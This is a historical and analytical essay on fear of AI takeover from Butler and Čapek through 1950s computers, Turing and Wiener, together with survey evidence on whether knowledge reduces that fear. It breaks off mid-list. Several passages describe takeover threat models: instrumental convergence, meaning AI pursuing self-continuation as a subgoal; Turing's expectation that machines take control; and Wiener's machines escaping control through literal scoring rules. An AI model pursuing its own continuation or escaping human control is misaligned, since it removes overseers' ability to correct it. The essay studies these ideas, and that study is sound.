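# Fear of artificial intelligence taking over from humans since the 1940s, and whether understanding AI reduces it

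## What people fear, and what it would mean to understand AI

Fear of artificial intelligence (AI) taking over from humans is the worry that machines able to do mental work will outdo people, take their jobs or rule them. The worry is older than the computer, but it became a regular subject for newspapers, essayists and scientists only after 1946, when the public first saw electronic computers. Warnings have continued since then, and one common reply is that the people who worry don't know how the machines work and would be less afraid if they did.

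Whether fear of intelligent machines comes from ignorance is partly a factual question, and people have studied it with surveys and experiments. But "fear" and "understanding" can each mean several things, so a finding about one kind of fear and one kind of understanding may not hold for others.

### What counts as fear

The mildest fear is that machines will surpass people at things people value in themselves, such as reasoning, writing or chess. In its extreme form, this is a fear of superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all mental work. Replacement fear is the fear that machines will do people's work or thinking in their place. Takeover fear is the fear that machines will escape human control and rule, displace or destroy humanity. In its most serious form, it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss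 of human power over the future.

None of these implies the others. A chess champion can lose to a program and still have a career and an audience. A machine that translates worse than a professional can still replace her if it is cheap enough. And a machine could in principle outperform everyone at everything while doing only what its owners want. Understanding AI may also affect each fear differently. A lesson on how a chatbot produces text might reassure someone who imagines that it secretly hates its users, but it doesn't help a translator whose clients have already left.

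Pollsters may ask about a feeling (are you worried?), a belief (how likely is it?) or a political concern (should the government act?), and a headline writer can call a high score on any of them fear. In *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov asked how capable AI would be in ten years compared with professionals at various tasks. Of those who answered, 57% expected it to be better at translating languages and 32% at diagnosing medical conditions. These figures measure beliefs about AI surpassing people, and a respondent who ticked "much better" may have dreaded the prospect or looked forward to it.

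People's support for regulating AI also doesn't closely follow how worried they feel about it. Axios's *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that about 37% of Americans in a Vanderbilt University poll said AI made them worried about job security, while 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats wanted AI regulated. Young people were much more worried about jobs than people of retirement age, as expected given that retired people have no job to lose. Yet support for regulation was nearly the same among the under-30s (56%) and the over-65s (58%).

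Experts show a similar split between belief and concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the group must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

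### What counts as understanding

"Understanding AI" has at least five meanings in this debate:

- general education, meaning years of schooling or a grasp of textbook science
- technical knowledge of how AI systems work
- experience of using them
- self-rated knowledge, or how much people say they know, which may reflect confidence more than knowledge
- acquaintance with the arguments about risk

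Researchers often use the term "AI literacy" to cover knowing what AI is, how it works, and how to use and judge it. They measure this knowledge either with tests that have right and wrong answers or by asking people to rate their own knowledge. Self-ratings are easier to collect but less reliable.

Using AI regularly does not necessarily teach people how it works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, only 28% correctly chose that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it looks the answer up in a database. Regular users answered almost the same way, at 27% and 44%. Use may still teach people something, since frequent users did better than non-users on how AI learns to write.

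People can also know the technology without knowing the arguments about its risks. Every one of Field's experts had at least a little knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, but 63% of them, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is a central argument for fearing an AI takeover. It holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because those help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with the harder machine-learning concepts, though this gap was smaller. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and the experts rated their own familiarity, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a gap as wide as the first is probably real.

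A hypothetical university researcher trains neural networks, rarely talks to a chatbot, has never read an argument about AI risk and is modest about what she knows. Her neighbour left school at sixteen, uses a chatbot every day, believes that it looks things up, and considers himself well informed. She has far more general education and technical knowledge, but he has more experience with AI and rates his own knowledge more highly. If he is less frightened than she is, the pair would be evidence that understanding reduces fear in a survey that measured use or self-rated knowledge, but evidence against it in one that tested technical knowledge.

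### The deficit model and its rival

The deficit model is the view that the public fears a technology because it lacks knowledge of it, and that teaching people about it will reduce the fear. The name comes from British debates about science in general. In 1985 a Royal Society committee under Walter Bodmer reported on the gap between scientists and the public, and a programme of research followed. The physicist John Ziman, who had sat on the committee, summarised early results at a London conference in 1990. Adults had averaged about eleven correct answers to twenty very simple questions, such as whether the earth goes around the sun. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, found this distressing, but argued that a "simple 'deficit' model" could not explain much of what the researchers saw. People judged scientific claims partly by who made them and what that person stood to gain.

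The fullest statement of the model is in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), by Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, later researchers who set out to test it. They describe the model as tracing resistance to technology to "ignorance, superstition and fear", and as predicting that people who understood the science behind nuclear energy or microwave cooking would be much less sceptical and would judge more as experts do. This combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that people who know less fear more, that teaching them would lower the fear, and that the fear was mistaken to begin with.

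The third claim is especially doubtful for fear of an AI takeover, because experts don't share a single view that the public could adopt. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

The rival view is that knowledge can reveal real grounds for fear. Someone who learns what asbestos does to lungs rightly becomes more afraid of it. Ziman's survey data contained both patterns. Better-informed people were keener on developing new and more powerful computers, but more opposed to research on human embryos. A third possibility is that learning firms up opinions without pushing them in any one direction, in which case an average over everybody would show almost no effect. Allum and colleagues cite work on agricultural biotechnology in which high knowledge went with both very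 positive and very negative attitudes. Even so, Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the deficit model against its critics' account and found that knowledge clearly mattered to attitudes.

People who fear AI less do not necessarily understand it better. In the survey that Mishra reanalysed, a third of respondents thought programmers had written down rules for how AI should write. This mistake is comforting because it suggests that the programmers know what the AI will do. Mishra points out that people who make the database error, thinking a chatbot retrieves verified facts, are also likely to trust it more than they should. Correcting either mistake might well make a person more worried. So when students report less anxiety after a course on AI, they may have lost an unfounded fear, gained false reassurance or simply got used to the subject. Researchers cannot tell which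 from the anxiety score alone. Changes in takeover fear are even harder to interpret, because nobody yet knows how much fear is warranted.

### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on knowledge and fear consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores are related. It ranges from −1, where one score falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1, where both rise together in a straight line. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. If knowledge and fear correlate at *r* = −0.2, then *r*² = 0.04, and knowledge accounts for 4% of the variation in fear. The other 96% is associated with other factors, such as temperament, job, politics, recently watched films and measurement error.

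If knowledge and fear scores both follow the usual bell curve and their correlation *r* is −0.2, about 44% of the more knowledgeable half of a population will have above-average fear, against about 56% of the less knowledgeable half. A large survey will detect this difference easily, but knowing someone's quiz score would barely help anyone guess how frightened that person is. A short quiz with many easy items doesn't distinguish well between people's levels of knowledge. This pulls the correlation towards zero, so the true correlation is often somewhat stronger than the published one.

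In Field's survey, people more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in agreement, and with 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

Even a strong correlation between knowledge and calm would not show that teaching reduces fear, because something else may produce both. Interest could do so, since Ziman reports that people in the British surveys who knew more about science were also more interested in it, and interested people presumably read more and start out friendlier. Similarly, a teenager who loves computers may learn about them because they do not frighten him. Confidence is a particular problem when people rate their own knowledge, because a confident person will claim to know a lot and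 deny being anxious, whether or not either is true. Education and gender can also produce a misleading correlation, and Allum and colleagues warn that causal explanations are particularly suspect when a study has not allowed for them. Field's correlation has the same weakness, because most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single AI safety fellowship, and people who join such a fellowship were probably worried before they learned the vocabulary.

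An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets taught. Field included a small one, which randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, and a brief passage teaches little, so the result is weak evidence about teaching in general. It does illustrate how a correlation can exist in a group whose opinions hardly change after reading the argument.

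### Butler and Čapek

All of these fears except replacement fear appear in a letter that the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed as *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, a young English writer, signed it Cellarius. He argued, half in jest, that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants and that people were breeding their own successors: "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." More and more men were already "bound down as slaves to tend them", and Butler expected machines to keep creating work for people. He thought machines might rule kindly, keeping humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and that humans would probably be better off, but he then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He later built the letter into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has given up machinery, where he also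 addressed the reassurance that machines are not conscious. The Erewhonian sage who argues against machines replies that they have little consciousness now, as a mollusc does, but that this is "no security" against their having it later.

Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", centres on the fear of being replaced. Its robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh, and one of them does the work of two and a half people. When the factory's commercial director boasts of cheap bread, its builder, Alquist, answers that "all the workers in the world will be out of a job". Ten years later the robots declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than humans and call for the extermination of mankind. Until then the managers are reassuring. The head of robot psychology says robots have no will and no soul, and when some of them grind their teeth and smash things,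 he attributes it to a technical disorder. The person most frightened of them is Nana, an old nurse who has to read the newspaper syllable by syllable. The deficit model would predict that the least educated character is the most afraid, but in the play she is right and the specialists are wrong. However, she objects to the robots because she believes making them offends God, which is not evidence that they will revolt.

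## The press and the computer makers, 1946–1960

Butler and Čapek wrote about imaginary machines, but in February 1946 the US Army showed reporters a real one. ENIAC was a 30-ton electronic calculator that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had designed to work out artillery tables. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers and pressed a button, and the machine finished in a second, before anyone had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to compute the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to reach its target.

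### ENIAC, WHIRLWIND and UNIVAC in the news

*ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) collects the headlines that followed. On 15 February the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin ran "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", which describes a machine surpassing people, though the tone is closer to local pride than to dread. The Philadelphia Record reported that ENIAC "Does Work of 20,000 Persons", describing replacement without complaint. The Los Alamos Times came closest to takeover fear on 26 February, when it called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", but the rest of the sentence praised its speed and its freedom from mistakes. An editorial cartoon in the Evening Bulletin on 12 March showed people giving up control voluntarily, with government officials standing in front of ENIAC, waiting for it to settle the ratio of prices to wages.

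In a 1949 newspaper column about machines laughing at men, Hal Boyle complained that the machine age was making people unnecessary by taking over their functions. This was a fear of replacement, but by gadgets of all kinds rather than computers in particular.

Scientists were already comparing computers with brains when reporters took up the comparison. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose 1945 plan for ENIAC's successor called the switching elements "neurons", the main parts "organs" and the number store "memory". Only "memory" caught on. Von Neumann himself avoided calling computers brains, but Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, called them that in *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers. The book describes ENIAC as having a father, the Army's Ordnance Department, and earning his living "by electronic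 thinking". Berkeley defined a mechanical brain as any machine that handles information, moves it between its parts and flexibly controls the order of its own operations. His definition included a device of relays and two light bulbs that he taught readers to build at home. He was not an alarmist, though Communications of the ACM notes elsewhere that he gave a chapter to how society might control such machines.

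A few years later, on 16 December 1951, the CBS journalist Edward Murrow "interviewed" a computer on television and confessed to "considerable trepidation". Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built the computer, WHIRLWIND, for the US Navy. It flashed a greeting on its screen, answered a question about rocket fuel, and calculated that the $24 paid for Manhattan in 1626 would have grown, at 6% interest, to about $4 billion. Murrow said he had understood neither the rocket question nor the answer. His reaction, if it was fear at all, was a mild fear of being surpassed.

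On election night, 4 November 1952, CBS used UNIVAC, one of the first computers sold to businesses, to forecast the presidential result. With about 5% of the vote in, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Eisenhower. Pollsters had not expected a landslide, so UNIVAC's operators assumed the forecast was wrong and held it back for two hours. The forecast was within four electoral votes of the result. The New York Times critic Jack Gould nevertheless complained that the machine was less efficient than a human being.

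Sig Mickelson, who ran news at CBS, later explained that the network had decided to "humanise" UNIVAC and treat it half as a joke, because viewers might not be ready for too much high technology. CBS was therefore comparing the computer to a person to reassure viewers. A description of a computer as a brain or a colleague is not in itself evidence of fear.

Martin argues that the ENIAC headlines shaped American attitudes for decades, but the evidence is thin. It consists of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles, from clippings that survived in the records of a lawsuit, and Martin mostly analyzed their headlines. Martin concedes that the influence of the press is hard to assess and that readers interpret what they see through their own experience. Surveys from 1963 onward did find many Americans who saw computers as awesome thinking machines. But by then Americans had also been exposed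 to 17 years of films, television and office gossip about computers, and editors may have printed "brain" partly because it matched what readers already thought.

### The builders' reply

The reassurances began at the same time as the headlines. On 15 February 1946 the New York Journal-American reported the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking, and the Baltimore Sun carried the same message from John Mauchly, ENIAC's co-inventor. That October, Mauchly told a high-school student who had written to him that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". He explained that someone had to work out which arithmetic it should do, so bigger machines would make trained mathematicians more necessary.

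Four years later, John Kobler's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (The Saturday Evening Post, 18 February 1950) contrasted the views of the computer builders with those of their best-known critic. Talk of mechanical brains infuriated Howard Aiken, who had designed Harvard's Mark I, II and III computers. "They can't think any more than a stone," he said. He called the machines timesaving tools and said there would never be a substitute for the mathematician. IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, said that no machine could replace the scientist and that IBM's machines only left him more time for creative thinking.

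Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought computers really were like brains. They remembered, chose and corrected their mistakes, and he thought they could even have something like nervous breakdowns. He warned that they would devalue the human brain as earlier machines had devalued the arm, until an average person had nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He also feared what greedy individuals or totalitarian governments could do with them. Kobler reported that the men who built the machines "do not share these terrors". They expected computers to create hundreds of thousands of new jobs, as the industrial revolution had "eventually" done. That comparison leaves out the people who lost their jobs in the meantime.

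Kobler also explained why a computer needed people. A mathematician first had to break a problem into additions and subtractions, weed out the errors and put the instructions into punched code. The machine would produce nonsense if the instructions contained any. Preparing one bomber problem took two days, and the Mark II then ran for 36 hours. Solving it by hand would have taken a month of round-the-clock work.

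By the end of the decade people in computing were looking back on this reply as a habit of their profession. Paul Armer, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recalled that computer builders had rushed to defend the human intellect. His paper, *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, is often dated 1963, but a bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces lists it first as a RAND paper of 30 September 1960 and then as an article in the magazine Datamation for March 1963. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) similarly recalled a cliché of computing conferences, that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it, "except when it goes wrong". He allowed that the cliché had been useful for explaining the computers of the time.

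The reply described those computers accurately, but it did not answer most of the fears. Telling people who did arithmetic for a living that the machine only did arithmetic was no reassurance. Before ENIAC, the Army had trained about 100 people, mostly women with college degrees, to calculate its artillery tables on desk machines, and "computer" was their job title. A machine also doesn't have to think to replace a worker. Wiener's own example was the steam shovel, with which no labourer could compete at any wage he could live on. The builders' point about obedience supports his fear of tyranny, since a dictator would want a machine that does exactly as it is told. The reply does count against one takeover fear, that machines will revolt like Čapek's robots, but only for machines like those of 1950.

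The manufacturers also helped spread the image they were fighting. IBM displayed its big calculator in Manhattan under the company motto, THINK, and its staff told Kobler that the machine had a temperament. In March 1955 Time put Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's president, on its cover, in front of a cartoon robot, with the caption "Clink. Clank. Think." Maney writes in *Pioneering the Science of Information* that the magazine reported that visitors to the Monsanto chemical company knew its new IBM 702 as "the giant brain".

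### Clerks, cartoons and nine layoffs

By then computers were moving into offices, and jokes about them were increasingly about jobs. In the summer of 2000 Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history, came across boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes several. In one, a tearful executive admits that he is sentimental about one button on a computer because it does the job he had when he joined the firm. In another, a boss shouts, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the company has an electronic brain for that. In the 1957 film *Desk Set* a computer dismisses a whole research department, the head of the network, and the engineer who installed the machine, although he isn't on the payroll. These examples all concern machines replacing workers rather than ruling people.

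The cartoons show that editors expected readers to recognise the worry, but they do not necessarily show the widespread insecurity that Yood sees in them, because people can laugh at a joke about automation without worrying about it. The clippings also come from the files of a company that had reason to save any coverage that might hurt its sales. The manufacturers' response is better evidence. They ran a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, to counter the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. Companies rarely go to that trouble over a worry they think is trivial, though these manufacturers may have misjudged how common it was.

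Yood attributes little of the fear to ignorance of electronics. Before buying a computer, a firm usually sent in methods engineers to study who did what and which tasks a machine could take over. Employees who had to explain the dull parts of their jobs to these efficiency experts concluded that they would be replaced. Managers promised that nobody would be fired, but Yood writes that "all the signs suggested otherwise." Because employees feared losing their jobs, teaching them how computers worked would not have reassured them.

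The best contemporary check on these fears is a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study published in May 1960, though Yood dates it to 1961. In *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, Weinberg (1960) followed 20 offices that had installed large computers between 1954 and 1956. About 2,800 employees worked in the units directly affected, and a year after installation their employers had laid off nine of them, fewer than one in 300. According to Penn State's article, this suggests that the fears were largely unwarranted.

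Yood finds the figure a bit misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce their female staff. Weinberg's other numbers support this. Employment in the affected units fell by about 25% that year, or roughly 700 of 2,800 jobs. About a third of the employees moved to other positions, some within the same unit, and close to a sixth quit, retired, died or took leave. Offices prepared for the reduction by hiring fewer people, and one hired married women as temporary staff so it could later give their jobs to permanent employees.

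Of the 915 employees in the new computer jobs, only 52 came from the affected units, and few were women or older workers. Total employment at 17 of the offices still grew by an average of 7% in four years, but clerical employment nationwide grew by 15%.

Most of the clerks who feared losing their pay in the 1950s were therefore wrong, at least in large, growing firms during a boom. Those who thought the machine would take over their work had a much better case, since more than 80% of the affected employees did jobs such as posting, checking, filing, computing and tabulating. The people who lost out were largely those who would have applied for those jobs and never knew that a vacancy had disappeared, and a count of layoffs leaves them out. Weinberg did not collect data on how employees felt, so the study doesn't show how many were afraid, but it does record that managers made special efforts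 to "allay the fears" of their staff. One insurance company's chairman promised in writing that nobody would lose a job because of the new computer.

### Talks on the BBC

British newspapers called computers brains as eagerly as American ones did. On 1 November 1946, The Times ran a report on ENIAC under the headline "An Electronic Brain". The mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had tested the machine in Philadelphia, wrote in to object. The paper printed his letter under the headline "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought", but was still writing about "The Mechanical Brain" in 1949.

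On the radio, scientists could speak at length without newspaper headlines framing what they said. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) examines the scripts of BBC talks from 1946 to 1956, most of them about 20 minutes long. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist, announced Britain's planned Automatic Computing Engine and hoped it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. Jones finds no anxiety in the talk. A month later Hartree credited computers with "a limited amount of judgement", since they could choose their next step based on an earlier result, but he insisted that the programmer had thought out every choice in advance.

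In June 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay tried to reassure listeners in a different way. He explained binary numbers and computer storage, apparently to show them how banal a computer's basic operations were. Jones points out that nobody knew how the brain worked, so its basic operations might look just as banal. The zoologist J. Z. Young, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures that year, thought that taking a living thing apart could not fully explain it, because what mattered was how the parts were organised. On that view, a machine and a brain could be built from quite different parts and still behave alike.

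People who knew about computers tended to be confident that the machines could not think. Jones finds that most of the speakers who were mathematicians, physicists or engineers dismissed the idea, while those who had studied brains were usually more open to it. Both groups had exceptions, including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who remarked that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". But these speakers were arguing about whether machines could think, not whether people should fear them. Their audiences also differed in size. Darwin, Hartree and Young spoke on the Home Service, which had about 39% of the BBC's radio audience in 1949, while MacKay and Jefferson spoke on the highbrow Third Programme, which had about 1%.

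Wiener is the only broadcaster Jones knows of who raised the social consequences. On 30 April 1951 he told listeners that the price of a controlling machine would probably fall to some hundreds of pounds, about the cost of one labourer, and that factories which enriched a few people but left their former workers without jobs were not "socially safe". Within days Hartree returned to the air and assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Alan Turing, speaking in the same series on 15 May, agreed that a computer could do only what people ordered it to do, but said they would not always know what they were ordering.

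## Turing, Wiener and Eiseley on machines that surpass people, 1949–1960

Turing and Hartree had disagreed about thinking machines for more than four years by the time Turing answered Hartree on the radio. The dispute had reached a wider public in June 1949, when a brain surgeon described what a machine would have to do before he would consider it equal to a brain.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London on 9 June 1949. He said he would agree that machine equals brain only when a machine composed a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by shuffling symbols at random, and knew that it had done so. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused or misery at its mistakes. A machine might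 be built to signal such feelings, but he dismissed that as "an easy contrivance".

Jefferson could have met a machine that wrote like Shakespeare and still denied that it thought, because people can check whether a machine has produced a sonnet but cannot check in the same way whether it felt anything at the time. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, quotes his medical argument that nerves alone cannot explain animals or people, because hormones and emotion affect everything they do. That is a fair reason to doubt that a computer built from valves has a mind like a person's.

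Jefferson worried that people would come to believe in thinking machines. He said the idea suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wore away the religious beliefs that kept people behaving well. Hartree had gone further in November 1946, when he told The Daily Telegraph that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". Both men feared that people would think less of one another, not that machines would outdo, replace or rule them.

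The Times reported the lecture and asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a reply. Turing, its deputy director, said he saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) describes two reactions to Turing's opinion. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, was alarmed to hear it from a man who understood computers very well. He wrote to The Times urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing, and warned that people might have to guard against hostile machines as Butler's Erewhonians had. The British Medical Journal printed Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that reassured readers by suggesting that Turing probably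 "did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) gave his full answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* that October. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. In its best-known version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered the paper as propaganda meant to make philosophers and scientists take machine intelligence seriously. He also remembered Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud.

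Turing may have settled on conversation because of his critics. As late as October 1949 he was still using chess as his example of machine intelligence. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later recalled hearing him do so at a Manchester seminar that month. Polanyi thought a machine could play chess because people can specify the rules, while Jefferson asked for poetry instead. Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture survives, with heavy pencil marks beside the sonnet passage and beside a summary of Descartes, who had proposed conversation as the way to tell people from machines. Gonçalves infers that Turing designed the game to meet these challenges. The pencil marks make that plausible, at least for Jefferson's challenge.

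The paper considers nine objections, including the argument from consciousness. Turing replied that this argument applies equally to people. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined a machine defending its sonnet in an oral examination. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a sustained performance like that an easy contrivance.

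This is a good reply to someone who judges people by their conversation but machines by their parts. However, another person also has a nervous system like one's own, which is some reason to think that she feels as one does, and a machine's clever answers don't provide that reason. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious but thought nobody needed to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines could think. He was right as far as fear is concerned, because a machine that felt nothing could still win a poetry competition or take a poet's job.

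Turing next addressed the claim that machines will never do some particular thing, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, inflexible and built for one narrow purpose, and he attributed many of the limitations to small storage. He answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by saying that a machine playing the imitation game would make arithmetic errors on purpose.

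Turing also wrote that describing how a machine could do something machines supposedly can't do makes little impression, because people think that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". Understanding could therefore reduce fear without making anyone safer, since a person who learns how a machine does something may stop being impressed by it, even though the machine can do as much as before.

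Ada Lovelace's objection was over a century old when Hartree revived it in 1949. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree allowed that later machines might learn, and Turing agreed with him that Lovelace had described only what she had evidence for. Turing rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise people. He said that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He thought the claim rested on the mistaken assumption that whoever knows a fact knows everything that follows from it.

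A critic could fairly deny machines credit for surprising Turing, on the grounds that his surprise shows only his own carelessness and no originality in the machine. But the carelessness matters a great deal to whether people control machines, since someone who gives an order without working out its consequences does not control those consequences. Turing's plans would have reduced that control further. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside.

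### "Heads in the sand"

Turing's shortest reply to an objection is the most relevant to the link between understanding and fear. He imagined an opponent who says, "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", and that we should therefore hope and believe they cannot do it. Turing wrote that people seldom say this openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all", because we like to believe that humans are superior and in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He guessed that the feeling was strongest in intellectual people, since "they value the power of thinking more highly than others". He thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

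This is an early claim that intellect can increase the fear of being surpassed, but Turing attributed the fear to what a person has to lose. A classics professor who knows nothing about computers has a lot to lose if machines make intellectual ability less valuable, and a computer engineer may have just as much to lose. His guess is therefore compatible with technical knowledge raising fear, lowering it or having no effect.

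The fear Turing described can also lead to disbelief. His frightened intellectual says that machines will never think, so a pollster who asked only how likely superhuman AI is would record him as a sceptic, and possibly as a calm one. If Turing was right, some educated people's confidence that machines cannot match them comes from fear. But almost any answer would then fit the theory. To test it, a researcher would have to ask separately how bad thinking machines would be and how likely they are, then see whether the people who dread them most also rate them least likely, particularly among those who prize intellect.

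Turing had no such data. In a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that unwillingness to admit a rival occurs "as much amongst intellectual people as amongst others", though they had "more to lose". By 1950 he was calling it "quite strong" in intellectual people. In between he had spent a year arguing with professors, who were almost the only people with a platform from which to attack him. Jefferson and Hartree fit his description up to a point, because both denied that the machines could think and both thought that believing they could would have terrible results. But they also gave reasons, and having a motive for their view doesn't make it wrong.

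Turing also answered only half of the objection. It is plainly wishful to conclude that machines cannot think because it would be dreadful if they did, but he did not address whether it would be dreadful until the following year.

### Turing's 1951 talks

In his BBC talk of 15 May 1951, Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would, "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats could in theory surpass people too, he said, but people have lived with them for so long without the animals getting much cleverer that they no longer worry about it. He thought the danger from machines was closer and would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, if it came at all. He called it "certainly something which can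 give us anxiety".

Turing spoke more bluntly in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk from about the same time. He expected intellectuals to oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

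Turing treated three fears differently. He expected machines to surpass and humble people, even if people could still switch them off. He played down the fear of replacement. He also expected machines to take control, but he offered little argument for this and relied on a satirical novel. Machines that didn't die and could talk to each other might become cleverer, but that doesn't explain why they would take control.

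Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Gonçalves quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland, who in 2004 called these passages "comic-strip stuff", and Diane Proudfoot, who in 2015 read them as gentle mockery of the fear of machines, with a serious edge. Gonçalves reads them as satire aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own power, and shows that Turing made the same points every year from 1947 to 1951. Even if Turing was joking, he probably believed some of it, because he kept repeating it, once in an official report. Little in the talks suggests that it frightened him.

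Turing told his BBC listeners that it was customary to offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could imitate, such as writing good English or being influenced by sex appeal. "I cannot offer any such comfort," he said, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set." He hoped that nobody would try very hard to give machines human bodies, because he expected the results to be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

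### Wiener's literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener argued that machines could escape human control without wanting to, an argument he developed over about eleven years. In 1949 The New York Times invited him to describe the coming machine age, but after a mix-up over two drafts it never ran the article. Markoff (2013) later published extracts in the same newspaper. In a passage about machines replacing people, Wiener warned of cruelty by employers. If people combined the new machines with the value that existing factories set on human beings, he wrote, they were in for "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

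Wiener also began an argument about control in the draft. He wrote that machines will do what people ask of them, which may not be what people ought to ask. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father's wish for money comes true exactly as he worded it, when he receives compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

Wiener brought both warnings to a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He expected "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour, but thought farm workers would be partly protected because fields, crops and weather vary so much. A decision-making machine that cannot learn, he wrote, will take its instructions literally, while one that can learn need not decide as its owners would have. He warned that people who hand their responsibility to either kind will find it coming back to them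 in a worse form.

The complete argument is in Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a four-page article in the journal Science. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People give a machine a goal by writing down a rule for scoring results, such as the rule for winning a game.
2. The rule leaves out things that people want but did not think to mention.
3. The machine learns strategies that its programmers did not foresee, and it ranks them by the rule alone.
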